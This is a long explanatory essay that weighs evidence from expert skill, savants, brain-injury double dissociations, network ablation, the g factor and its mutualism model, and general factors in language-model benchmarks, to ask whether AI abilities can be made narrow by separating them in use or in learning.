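Experts are common and easy to test, unlike savants, who are rare and often poorly documented. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a good club player and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each, and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. At the first attempt, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master did no better than the others. Later studies with more players found that masters do have a small advantage even with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. But this advantage is tiny compared with the one they have on real positions, so their better memory is mostly specific to chess.

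Training can produce the same effect in somebody with no special gift. Bates describes an experiment by Ericsson, Chase and Faloon with a college student whose IQ was around 100. After about 230 hours of practice, he could repeat close to 80 random digits, while most people manage about seven. He was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as race times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could remember only about six.

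Research on *skill transfer*, improvement on one task from training on another, has found similar results. In 2016, Sala and Gobet pooled studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren and found an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation on school and cognitive tests. However, hardly any of the studies compared chess with another new activity, so the gain might have come from the novelty of the lessons. In their 2017 analysis of music lessons, the average gain was about half as large, and close to zero in the best-designed studies. A 2016 review of memory training by Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme found that people got better at tasks like the ones they had practised, but it found no convincing improvement in reasoning or schoolwork when the comparison group had also done some kind of training.

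So learning chess teaches people chess and very little else. These experiments didn't test whether a chess player needs much else, because every child in them could already talk, follow instructions and understand what it means to win. To show that chess is separable in learning from those abilities, researchers would have to find somebody who had learned chess without ever acquiring them.

Experts have general abilities as well as a narrow skill. A chess grandmaster may be useless at tennis and no better than average at economics, but can still book a flight, read an opponent's published games and decide when to change coaches. Grandmasters learn to do these things in much the same way as everyone else. A research chemist also uses general abilities throughout the workday, to judge whether an instrument is faulty or a colleague is mistaken. Describing the chemist as "a narrow chemistry system"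 leaves out most of what makes the chemist useful.

Savants are a better model for narrow AI because some of them lack abilities that nearly everyone else has. But those people depend on others. Christopher cannot look after himself, so he lives in a sheltered community, and his siblings have him to stay and take him on holiday. When he learned Epun, linguists chose the lessons, wrote out the vocabulary and checked his answers. A person's skill can far exceed their general ability, but in all of these cases the person either keeps considerable general ability or lives among people who help with what they can't do.

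## Brain damage and damaged networks

Savants' abilities develop unevenly, so it is hard to tell what each skill needed to develop. Brain injury looks like cleaner evidence because the patient had two abilities and lost one. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through such patients, give most weight to a *double dissociation*, in which one patient has ability A without ability B and another has B without A.

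### Two patients with opposite memory losses

In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that new information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), explains how a classic pair of patients, HM and KF, were relevant to this theory. After surgeons removed parts of the temporal lobes on both sides of HM's brain, he could not commit new events to long-term memory. But he could still repeat six digits in order and five in reverse, so his short-term memory was intact. This was compatible with the theory. If long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus something else, HM had lost only the additional part.

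A severe head injury had damaged KF's left parietal lobe. When given two digits to remember, he could recall only the first. According to the theory, he should have had great trouble learning anything new, but he performed normally on a test of learning pairs of items. When the psychologist Elizabeth Warrington first described KF to her colleague Tim Shallice, he told her that such a patient was theoretically impossible. They published the case together, and it moved psychologists towards theories in which information can reach long-term memory by another route.

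HM's case alone could not have shown that two mental abilities depend on separate systems. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of somebody with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both activities use the same knee, but running demands more of it. Similarly, when a single system handles two mental tasks, damage to it may leave a patient unable to do only the harder one.

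Even two patients with opposite patterns of scores can wrongly suggest that two tasks depend on separate systems. Suppose that one system does both tasks, and that task 1 withstands mild damage but collapses under severe damage, while task 2 gets steadily worse. A patient with mild damage might score 90% on task 1 and 60% on task 2, and one with severe damage might score 10% and 30%. Each is better at a different task, but the patient with severe damage scores lower on both. Shallice therefore recommends also checking that each patient does better than the other on one of the tasks. HM and KF pass this test, since HM was much better at repeating digits and KF was much better at learning.

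### What the inference assumes

Inferring separate memory systems in healthy people from HM and KF requires assumptions about what injuries do. One is that damage can remove components of the mind or the connections between them but can't add new ones, and that whatever is left works as it did before. A patient who relearns a task by using intact components in a new way does not break this assumption, but does make the test results harder to interpret. Karmiloff-Smith and Thomas add that checking whether an apparently intact ability works as before depends on how sensitive the test is, since a patient could get a normal score in an abnormal way.

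The other assumption is that healthy people all share one mental architecture. If they don't, HM's memory and KF's may have been organized differently before either man was injured. Silveri (2025), in *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology*, notes that researchers who study single patients rely on this assumption without always stating it.

*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) cites the clinical work of Kurt Goldstein, an early critic of the idea that the mind has separate parts. Goldstein found that brain lesions usually affect more than one function, and that a patient rarely loses one function completely while keeping all the others intact.

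Artificial networks satisfy both assumptions much better than patients do. *Ablation*, which means switching off part of a trained network to see what fails, leaves every other connection at the strength it had before. Researchers can also copy a network and damage each copy differently, knowing that the copies were identical beforehand. If opposite losses reliably reveal separate components, they should do so in artificial networks.

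### Opposite losses in a single network

The best-known counterexample concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. People with deep dyslexia may read "river" aloud as "ocean", and they are usually better with concrete words such as "table" than with abstract words such as "justice". A patient called PW read 67% of concrete words correctly but only 13% of abstract ones, according to Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005). Another patient, CAV, read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, knew of no other patient who did better with abstract words, but the contrast between PW and CAV could be taken as evidence that the brain has a separate system for each kind of word.

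Plaut and Shallice built a small network that pronounces words by way of their meanings, and trained it on forty words. It had 32 units for letters in particular positions, which fed through ten intermediate units to 98 units for features of meaning. Ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units in both directions, and further units turned the meaning into speech sounds. When the network reads a word, the letters first produce a rough version of its meaning, and the clean-up units then bring that version closer to the exact meaning. All the connections take part in reading both kinds of word.

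The researchers gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words. They then damaged the trained network in two places:

- When they removed 20% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units, the network became very bad at abstract words, while concrete words were relatively spared. PW had the same pattern.
- When they removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, concrete words suffered more than abstract ones, as in CAV.

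During training, the network had come to rely on the clean-up loop more for concrete words, because their many related features gave the loop more information to use. For abstract words, it relied more on the first, rough pass. Damage to each pathway therefore impaired one kind of word more than the other, although both pathways processed both kinds. Plaut (1995) concludes in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* that opposite losses need not correspond to separate components in any simple way.

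Plaut also compared many random lesions of the same size and found that their effects varied, which he takes as a warning about studies of single patients. As Malharin and colleagues describe his results, damage to the letter pathway mostly hurt abstract words and damage to the clean-up pathway mostly hurt concrete words, but either could occasionally do the reverse. A patient like CAV might therefore show a rare effect of ordinary damage.

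Malharin and colleagues tested this in an even simpler network, with no intermediate or clean-up units. They trained ten versions on 80 words and made ten copies of each, giving a hundred simulated patients. They then removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from letters to meanings. Most patients got worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage a few got worse at concrete words instead. When the researchers damaged the connections among the meaning units, almost every patient did worse on concrete words.

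The standard for a double dissociation in these simulations was lenient, since a simulated patient counted if its errors were larger for one kind of word than for the other. Among a hundred random lesions, a few are likely to show the unusual pattern by chance. But this supports Plaut's warning, because neuropsychologists who publish only the most striking patients also select unusual cases.

### The reply to Plaut

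Defenders of the method reply that double dissociation was never meant as proof. Davies argues that neuropsychologists use it as scientists use any other evidence, to choose the best explanation. Plaut's network adds a possible explanation, but separate components may still be the best one in a particular case. Even one patient can rule out a theory. Chater makes this point about models of reading, some of which cannot reproduce the performance of a patient who reads whole words well but can't read made-up ones. KF's case likewise ruled out the theory that everything passes through short-term memory.

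Bullinaria's reply draws on networks that he and Chater damaged by removing units, removing connections, weakening all the connections or adding random noise. Whichever method they used, the networks kept what they had learned best. Words that follow the usual rules of pronunciation lasted longer than exceptions, and common words lasted longer than rare ones, so the losses ran in one direction only. Small networks sometimes showed the opposite pattern as well, because a single unit could contribute so much to an answer that removing it changed the result wildly. The opposite pattern disappeared when Bullinaria and Chater used larger networks. Bullinaria thinks modellers may need tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task strictly requires.

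He doesn't dismiss Plaut's result on these grounds, although several layers in that network had only ten units. He accepts that the two pathways contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and says the remaining disagreement is about whether to call them modules, a word he would rather people stopped using. He also reports that a large network with no separate parts can show a strong double dissociation between common exceptions and rare regular items, so his own rule doesn't always hold.

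Bullinaria seems right that much of this dispute is about terminology, and for narrow AI the terminology hardly matters. An engineer can remove a model's knowledge of biology if there is some set of connections whose removal destroys that knowledge and spares what the engineer wants to keep, even if the knowledge has no compartment of its own. Plaut's lesions would not be enough for this purpose, because they left the network worse at one kind of word than the other without cleanly removing its ability with either.

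### Losing an ability after learning it

HM and KF both had healthy brains when they learned to talk, read and count. Their injuries show which abilities an adult can keep after losing others, but not whether a child could have learned the surviving abilities without ever having the lost ones.

Two abilities are *separable in use* if one keeps working after the other is removed. They are *separable in learning* if a system can acquire one without ever acquiring the other. Someone who learned to read by sounding out words and went deaf at forty can still read. Their reading is separable in use from hearing, even though hearing helped them learn to read.

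Abilities can also be separable in learning but not in use. A network trained on two skills might use the same units for both, so that removing one skill would ruin the other, even though separate networks could have learned each skill alone. So neither kind of separability reliably indicates the other.

When a network learns to read, its progress on one word can depend heavily on practice with others. Bullinaria gave a partly trained network extra practice on single words, then checked its pronunciation of "tint". Practice on "dint" improved "tint" more than practice on "tint" itself did, because the network already pronounced "tint" nearly correctly and had little error left to learn from. Practice on "pint" made "tint" worse, and practice on "comb" made almost no difference. Damage after training could make the network lose "pint" and keep "tint", but it would still have learned "tint"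 partly from other words.

Davies describes a model in which the parts of a network also divide up the work. The network can get from a word's spelling to its pronunciation directly or through its meaning. On its own, the direct route can learn every word, including exceptions such as "pint". If the route through meaning helps during training, the direct route doesn't have to learn all the exceptions. If the route through meaning is later damaged, the network may pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint", as some patients do. Both routes can work independently after training, but what each one learned depended on the other.

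The two kinds of separability support different plans for building narrow AI. If scientific skill is separable in use, developers might train a general-purpose model and then remove the dangerous parts, for instance by pruning it down to one skill. Developers can build a narrow system before a general one only if the skill is separable in learning, and cases like HM's cannot show that it is.

### Williams syndrome

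Developmental disorders look like better evidence, because they affect people from the start of life. Williams syndrome results from a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Most people with the syndrome have an intellectual disability. Many nevertheless speak fluently and recognise faces well, but find it very hard to copy a simple pattern of blocks. Some psychologists therefore saw the syndrome as a natural experiment in which language and face recognition had developed normally without normal spatial ability.

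Michael Thomas and Annette Karmiloff-Smith objected in 2002 that this treats a child with a genetic disorder like an adult with a lesion. It assumes that development can go wrong in one place while everything else develops normally, an assumption they call *Residual Normality* and consider unsupported. Brain systems influence one another as they grow, so a difference at birth may change all of them to some extent. An adult may then score normally on a test while doing the task in an unusual way.

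The adult pattern is also a poor guide to infancy. In 1999, Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues compared toddlers with Williams syndrome and toddlers with Down syndrome. Adults with Williams syndrome have much better vocabularies than adults with Down syndrome, but the two groups of toddlers were about equally delayed in vocabulary. The toddlers with Williams syndrome were better at noticing a change in the number of objects, although adults with Down syndrome do better with numbers than adults with Williams syndrome. These differences between toddlers and adults are hard to explain if a gene simply deletes one component. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues report more generally that infants with different genetic syndromes share many deficits, even when older children and adults with those syndromes differ considerably.

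Face recognition is more disputed. Experiments by Karmiloff-Smith's group suggested that people with Williams syndrome score well by attending to separate features, but in 2003 Tager-Flusberg and colleagues found that they process faces as wholes, as other people do. *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) rejects the whole objection. It argues that no developmental disorder provides evidence for a fundamentally different mental architecture, that the evidence supports Residual Normality, and that theories with separate components can accommodate change over development.

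If Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith are right, Williams syndrome doesn't show that the normal language system can develop alone. It may still show that a learner can reach fluent language by an unusual route, which is more useful to an engineer, who doesn't mind if a narrow system works abnormally. But people with Williams syndrome have poor spatial abilities rather than none, and they also have memory, social understanding and a good deal of general knowledge. Like the language savant Christopher, they show that abilities can develop to very different levels in one person, but not that one ability can develop when the others are absent.

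### Networks that specialise without being designed to

Karmiloff-Smith also doubted that specialised brain regions are there from birth. In *The Clue Is in the Genes . . . or Is It?* (2002), she argues that an adult's specialised regions for faces and language may be the result of development. Evolutionary psychologists tend to emphasise natural selection. Ilie and Jaeggi (2025), in *The modular mind and psychiatry*, treat mental modules as devices that evolved to solve our ancestors' recurring problems, though they agree that modules need suitable experience to develop.

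Whether this finding carries over to machines depends on what explains it. If faces have their own region of the brain only because recognising faces mattered to our ancestors, there is little reason to expect anything similar in a network. But if the separation arises because the information that distinguishes two faces is of little use for telling a chair from a kettle, networks that learn both tasks should separate them too.

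In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained image-recognition networks of one design to identify faces, classify objects, or do both. The features learned by the face network worked poorly for recognising objects, and those learned by the object network worked poorly for faces. The network trained on both tasks did well at both. Its design did not require it to keep the tasks separate, and it could have used all its units for both.

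The researchers then identified the units that mattered most for each task and switched them off. Switching off those for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and switching off those for objects did the reverse. The network thus showed a double dissociation that nobody had designed it to have. The researchers found the same tendency, to varying degrees, with other categories of image.

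The split between face and object recognition is the best case for carrying human findings over to machines. It was found in people and also appeared in a network with no evolutionary history or childhood, so the tasks themselves probably explain at least part of it. Evolution may still have contributed to the split in people, and other human splits may have no counterpart in networks. Recognizing faces and recognizing objects are also both kinds of picture recognition, which is very different from the mixture of skills a scientist uses.

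The lesions show only that the two skills are separable in use. The same study also shows that they are separable in learning, because the face network had learned to recognise faces without learning to classify objects. This evidence comes from training separate networks, and researchers would have to do that again for any other pair of skills.

### Switching off language and mathematics

Language and reasoning are a more important pair for narrow AI. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) starts from people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language through brain damage. Some can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what another person is thinking. Brain scans of healthy people also show that language regions respond very little to sums or logic puzzles.

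They use this to distinguish knowing the rules and patterns of a language from using language to do something, such as solve a problem or follow a story. Models of the time were nearly as good as people at grammar but much less reliable at reasoning. Later models reason far better, so that part of their description is out of date. The distinction still gives researchers a reason to look for a similar division inside a model.

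*The LLM Language Network* (2025), by AlKhamissi and colleagues, applied a method from brain imaging to 18 language models. The researchers gave the models ordinary sentences and strings of made-up words, and picked out the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. Switching off these units, about 1% of the total, made the models far worse at language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units did not. The researchers looked in the same way for units specialised in reasoning or in understanding other people, and found them in only some of the models.

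This variation is a reason not to generalise from one model. Copies of a network have the same architecture by construction, but models from different companies may not divide up their work in the same way. The assumption that all healthy people share one architecture has no obvious equivalent for AI models.

In *Math Neurosurgery* (2025), Christ and colleagues looked for connections that matter for solving mathematical problems but not for ordinary language. Removing these connections destroyed the models' mathematical ability with little effect on their general language ability. Slightly strengthening the same connections made the models better at mathematics.

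Language can survive the loss of mathematics, at least in the models tested, but it is harder to show that mathematics can survive the loss of language. A person with aphasia can move a chess piece or write down a sum, but a language model receives problems and gives answers as text. If it fails a reasoning test after losing its language units, it may have lost the ability to reason, or only the ability to read the question. Ordinary benchmarks cannot show which, because they measure performance rather than competence.

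Ablation also differs from a stroke when researchers search for which connections to remove. Stroke damage follows blood vessels, whereas Christ and colleagues chose their targets so that language would survive. Their result is still good evidence that the model can use language without the lost ability. But it is weaker evidence about how the model is organised than a clean loss from random damage would be.

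Damaging one ability in a network sometimes impairs others. In *How large language models encode theory-of-mind* (2025), Wu and colleagues identified connections that models depend on when they work out what somebody believes. Disturbing as few as one in every 100,000 of a model's connections made it much worse at this, but also worse at understanding language and at keeping track of where things are in a text. Inferring what someone believes from a story requires understanding the story, so this overlap may come partly from the task. If so, an engineer should expect more overlap in scientific work, which combines reading, calculating and judging evidence.

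In all of these experiments, researchers looked for divisions inside a model that had already learned from a very broad collection of text. Even a model with deliberate divisions can start out this way. For *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues split a language model into four parts, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and trained each part to specialise. Switching off a part mainly hurt performance on the tasks that needed it. But they had started from a pretrained general-purpose model, so the part for logic had general training before it specialised.

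## Why abilities go together in people and in language models

Damage to a brain or a network can remove one ability and leave another working. In healthy people, though, abilities tend to be strong or weak together. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also be fairly good at mental arithmetic and completing patterns of shapes. This correlation is the main evidence for the argument that a machine capable of world-changing science would be good at most other things too.

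### How strongly human abilities correlate

The psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in 1904, and researchers have since found it across many sets of tests and populations. Psychologists call it the *positive manifold* because nearly all the correlations between tests are above zero. A correlation of 0 means that a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on another, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other score exactly.

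The best-known survey is by the psychologist John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 data sets in 1993. He arranged abilities in three layers, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones in the middle and the general factor, or *g*, at the top. In 2003 he applied his method to 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. According to *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, he found nine lower-level factors and one large general factor.

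Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says the general factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. If ten tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the largest single dimension accounts for (1 + 9r)/10 of the variation, so a share of 40% requires a correlation of about 0.33 and a share of 60% requires about 0.56. With a correlation of 0.45, near the middle of that range, the score on one test accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in another, so many people will be much better at one than at the other.

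Real tests are less uniform than this. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, found that the data archive behind Carroll's work often contains low, zero or negative correlations. They suggest dropping the tests that produce these correlations from later versions of a battery. That is reasonable if a test is badly made, but a designer who drops every test that doesn't fit will find a strong general factor whatever people's minds are like. But Krakauer cites a study in which independently built test batteries gave general factors that correlated above 0.95, so the factor is unlikely to be a quirk of one battery.

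All these figures describe differences between people, not what a single mind needs to work. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that one general factor in people's scores does not imply one general intelligence module in the brain. Similarly, people with long arms usually have long legs, but losing a leg doesn't stop a person's arms from working.

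A researcher can also make the reverse mistake and overlook a necessary ability because it doesn't contribute to a correlation. For example, everybody who takes an arithmetic test and a memory test has to understand the instructions, but if they all understood them equally well, this ability would add nothing to the correlation between the tests. Unless engineers know what causes a correlation, they can therefore learn little from it about which abilities a system can do without.

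### Why the scores might correlate

Spearman thought that a single underlying capacity raises or lowers all the scores. On this view, *g* is like the temperature in a set of rooms, which makes the readings of several cheap thermometers correlate because they all respond to it. Candidates for the capacity include brain size, working memory and how fast the brain processes information. Van der Maas and colleagues object that researchers still don't agree on what the capacity is after a century of work. They also describe the possibility that *g* is like an economic index, which summarises companies' performance without causing it.

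Tests may also correlate because they draw on some of the same mental processes. Suppose two tests each depend on ten processes, four of which they share, and that people's strengths in the different processes are uncorrelated and vary equally. If each score is the sum of the ten strengths, the two tests will correlate at 0.4, even if no process is involved in every mental test.

Kovacs and Conway developed a modern version of this idea in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016). In their account, every test uses some processes specific to its subject and some general ones that control attention, and different tests use overlapping selections of both. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck had argued against earlier versions that some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, and that repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, although the tasks are obviously alike.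 They also argued that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability very specifically. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence for these objections is solid, and the last one is weaker against Kovacs and Conway's theory, which includes specialised processes that an injury could destroy.

The same genes and upbringing could make abilities correlate without any shared mental process, much as they make arm length correlate with leg length. A gene may affect the growth of many brain regions, and a childhood illness or a bad school may hold back several abilities at once.

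Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. They argued that abilities help one another to grow. A child who knows more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons better can work out what more words mean. They called this *mutualism* and described it with an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit each other:

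dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, and aᵢ sets how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help from the others, which depends on the person's genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. The first term makes an ability grow quickly at first and then level off at Kᵢ, and the second adds the growth that comes from the other abilities.

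Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing it by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ gives the level at which each ability settles:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

With two abilities that help each other equally, by an amount m between 0 and 1, this becomes x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁. Solving the pair gives:

x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²)

x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁)/(1 − m²)

Both abilities now depend on both limits. If K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated across people and have equal variance, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 2m/(1 + m²). This is 0.8 when m = 0.5 and 0 when m = 0. So two abilities can correlate strongly even when no trait that people start with affects both.

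If there are more abilities, the help between them can also be much weaker and still produce substantial correlations. Two abilities with m = 0.07 would correlate at only 0.14. But if ten abilities help one another by 0.07, every pair correlates at 0.42, and the largest dimension accounts for 48% of the variation, which is about what psychologists find in people. Such weak help is consistent with the studies of chess and music lessons, which found that learning one skill usually does little for others. Van der Maas and colleagues say that their model requires only sparse and weak links, and that a few can be negative.

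They also proved that a mutualism model with equal links and a single-capacity model with equal effects on every test predict exactly the same pattern of correlations. Researchers therefore cannot use correlations between adults' scores to distinguish these two models, and need to watch abilities develop instead.

In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) gave adolescents and young adults the same tests twice. Those who started with better vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. The links were small, accounting for about 4% and 2% of the differences in improvement. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight, in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*. Mutualism predicts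 this pattern, but participants weren't randomly assigned to have better vocabularies, so something else, such as an encouraging home, might explain part of it.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac has objected that *g* is already stable at age three, whereas mutualism should make the correlations grow during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise is wrong. The explanations are compatible, and van der Maas and colleagues think all of them may be partly true.

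### Brains that grow as a whole

A similar dispute about how the brain evolved bears on why people can do so many sciences even though natural selection never shaped their brains for science. In 1995, Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared the brains of 131 mammal species and found that overall brain size predicts the sizes of most brain parts very well. They attributed this to a shared developmental timetable, in which the parts whose neurons form latest grow most as brains get bigger. If they are right, selection for one ability could have enlarged regions that serve many others.

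Robert Barton and Paul Harvey argued in 2000 for *mosaic evolution*, in which parts of the brain can change size separately. They found that strongly connected parts tended to evolve together, independently of changes elsewhere in the brain. Overall brain size may still explain most of the differences between a mouse and a monkey, even if selection also adjusts particular systems.

Finlay and Darlington's result matters for narrow AI mainly because it offers a possible reason for human breadth that doesn't apply to machines. An engineer can enlarge a network for one task without enlarging a second network for another. But the size of a brain region is only a rough guide to what an animal can do with it, and neither study measured scientific ability or anything like it.

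### Which causes a designer could remove

Genes and schools are the easiest causes to rule out in a language model, because a network has neither. A rough equivalent is the money and skill of the company that trains it, which can improve everything the model learns, although the company can also spend all of that money on one task.

A single underlying capacity would be harder to remove, but a designer may not need to remove it. If *g* in people is something like processing speed, a designer could build a very fast network and teach it only Go. The network would have a lot of general capacity but only one skill. Someone worried about safety would still want to know how quickly it could learn other skills.

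Under mutualism, a designer can omit an ability, but the abilities that remain will be weaker. If someone has K₁ = 10, K₂ = 4 and m = 0.5, the equations give x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 12. If the second ability never develops, the first still develops, but only to 10. More practice or better data might make up the difference by raising K₁. The amount needed presumably depends on the task, and nobody knows what it would be for something like inventing a new technology.

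Narrow AI is hardest to build if different abilities use overlapping processes. If planning a series of experiments uses the same processes as planning a fraud, removing those processes would leave an AI unable to do either. Its designer could only withhold the particular knowledge that fraud requires. How well the argument from correlated human abilities applies to AI therefore depends a good deal on how much of the correlation comes from overlapping processes, which psychologists have not settled.

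### A general factor in language models

Researchers have applied the same statistics to language models. They treat each model like a person and each *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions, like a mental test.

The early studies disagreed about how many factors there are. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues described the models' performance with three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a dominant general factor. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve new problems. Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores to a few components so that they could predict how models would do on other tasks.

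Later studies have mostly found one large factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that a single factor fits a set of leaderboard benchmarks, with some remaining correlations between tests of similar content, such as two that both contain mathematics. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models, and all ten of its benchmarks are strongly related to the general factor. Krakauer used five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. Only 19 of his 39 models had scores on all five.

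| Who took the tests | Number of tests | Share of variation in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| People, in typical studies | Varies | 40–60% |
| 591 language models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 66% |
| 156 language models (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*) | 10 | 75% |
| 19 language models (Krakauer) | 5 | 90% |
| The same 19, allowing for release date | 5 | 77% |

These studies used somewhat different methods, and a short set of tests tends to give a higher figure than a long one with the same correlations. Even so, language models' scores correlate at least as strongly as people's, and probably more strongly.

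### Newer models, bigger models, shared data

Release date appears to explain some of the general factor but not most of it. In a sample that runs from 2023 to 2025, newer models do better on all the tests, which makes the scores correlate. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and analysed how far each model fell above or below the line. The general factor's share dropped from 90% to 77%. Progress was not perfectly steady, however, so a straight line may have left some of the trend in.

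Model size may also partly explain why abilities go together in language models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found an average correlation of 0.64 between models' scores on 19 kinds of reasoning problem from a public leaderboard. When he removed the part of each score that could be predicted from a model's number of parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network), the average fell to 0.48.

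Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for the size of the language models. In his data, an ordinary factor analysis produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. His preferred statistical model, which includes size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises, replaced it with two large factors of 41% and 36% and a smaller one of 14%. However, a version with the S-shaped curve and no term for size produced nearly the same three factors, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The number of factors therefore seems to reflect the choice of statistical method more than the language models themselves.

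The number of parameters is also only part of a model's size. Two models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text, and the one trained on more will probably do better on most tests. This difference could explain some of the remaining correlation of 0.48.

Shared training data may matter more than date or size. Developers train nearly all large language models on overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer notes that this could produce correlations without any shared mechanism. If every school in a country taught the same subjects and some schools were better than others, pupils' marks in history and chemistry would correlate even if knowing history didn't help with chemistry. None of these studies could test this explanation properly, because none of them varied the training data. A better test would train many models of the same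 size on deliberately different mixtures of text.

Leaked test questions may add to the effect. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Its training data probably included some of the earlier problems and their answers. If some models were trained on more leaked questions than others in every subject, scores on different subjects will rise together for a reason unrelated to ability.

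Krakauer thinks the general factor is now weakening as models specialise. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among models from the next six months and 64% among those released after that. But these groups contained eight, seven and four models, and he warns that the last is too small to support a firm conclusion. Several of the tests had also become too easy for the newest models. When every model gets nearly full marks, the remaining differences are mostly luck, which doesn't correlate across tests.

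Krakauer also removed the general factor, and the leftover correlations averaged −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one, but the average would be about −1/4 whatever the models were like, because the five tests contribute about equally to the factor. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science (0.59), as did school arithmetic with programming (0.53), while school arithmetic and graduate science correlated negatively (−0.80). This might reflect a real difference between hard reasoning and routine procedure. However, when he analysed separate periods, the link between mathematics and science fell from 0.92 to 0.13 within about a year, so the pattern may depend more on which models companies were releasing at the time.

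### Adding chess engines to the sample

All the systems in these studies are language models designed for many uses. Including a few narrow systems would change the result completely.

As an invented example, suppose that twenty language models take a chess test and a law test. They average 50 points on each, with a standard deviation of 15, and the two scores correlate at 0.8. Adding one chess engine, which gets 100 for chess and 0 for law, lowers the correlation to about 0.18. Adding a second lowers it to about −0.1. Adding a protein-structure model to the original twenty instead would raise the correlation to about 0.87, because it would get 0 on both tests. But if there were also a test of predicting protein structures, that model would get the top score on it and lower that test's correlations with the other two.

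Narrow systems already exist for chess and proteins. Krakauer's main analysis could not have included them, because it required a score on every benchmark, and a chess engine can't answer a question about law. This requirement is sensible for a study of language models, but it means that a general factor among them is no evidence that narrow systems are impossible.

The factor is still useful for forecasting what the usual methods will produce. If a company trains its next general-purpose model on broad data and the model turns out to be much better at physics, it will probably be better at biology and programming too. Anyone who expects it to stay weak at biology should have a specific reason. This is a good reason to distrust any plan that relies on a model turning out narrow by accident. These correlations can't show whether developers could make a model narrow on purpose.

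### Uneven models with correlated scores

Many users of language models would be surprised to hear that the models' abilities go together. *Jagged Intelligence* describes models that solve advanced mathematics problems but fail at some primary-school ones. In one of its examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. One question, about how many kiwis Oliver picked, mentioned that five of them were a bit smaller than average. All the models they tested in 2025 did substantially worse on such questions. The essay contrasts this with people, whose skill at one kind of problem often predicts their skill at similar ones.

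Models can show a general factor even when each one's abilities are very uneven. Suppose that three models score 90, 80 and 70 on programming and 40, 30 and 20 on counting letters. Each model scores 50 points higher on programming than on counting, but the models rank in the same order on both tests, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. Factor analysis compares each model's score on a test with the average for all the models, so a weakness that they all share doesn't affect the result.

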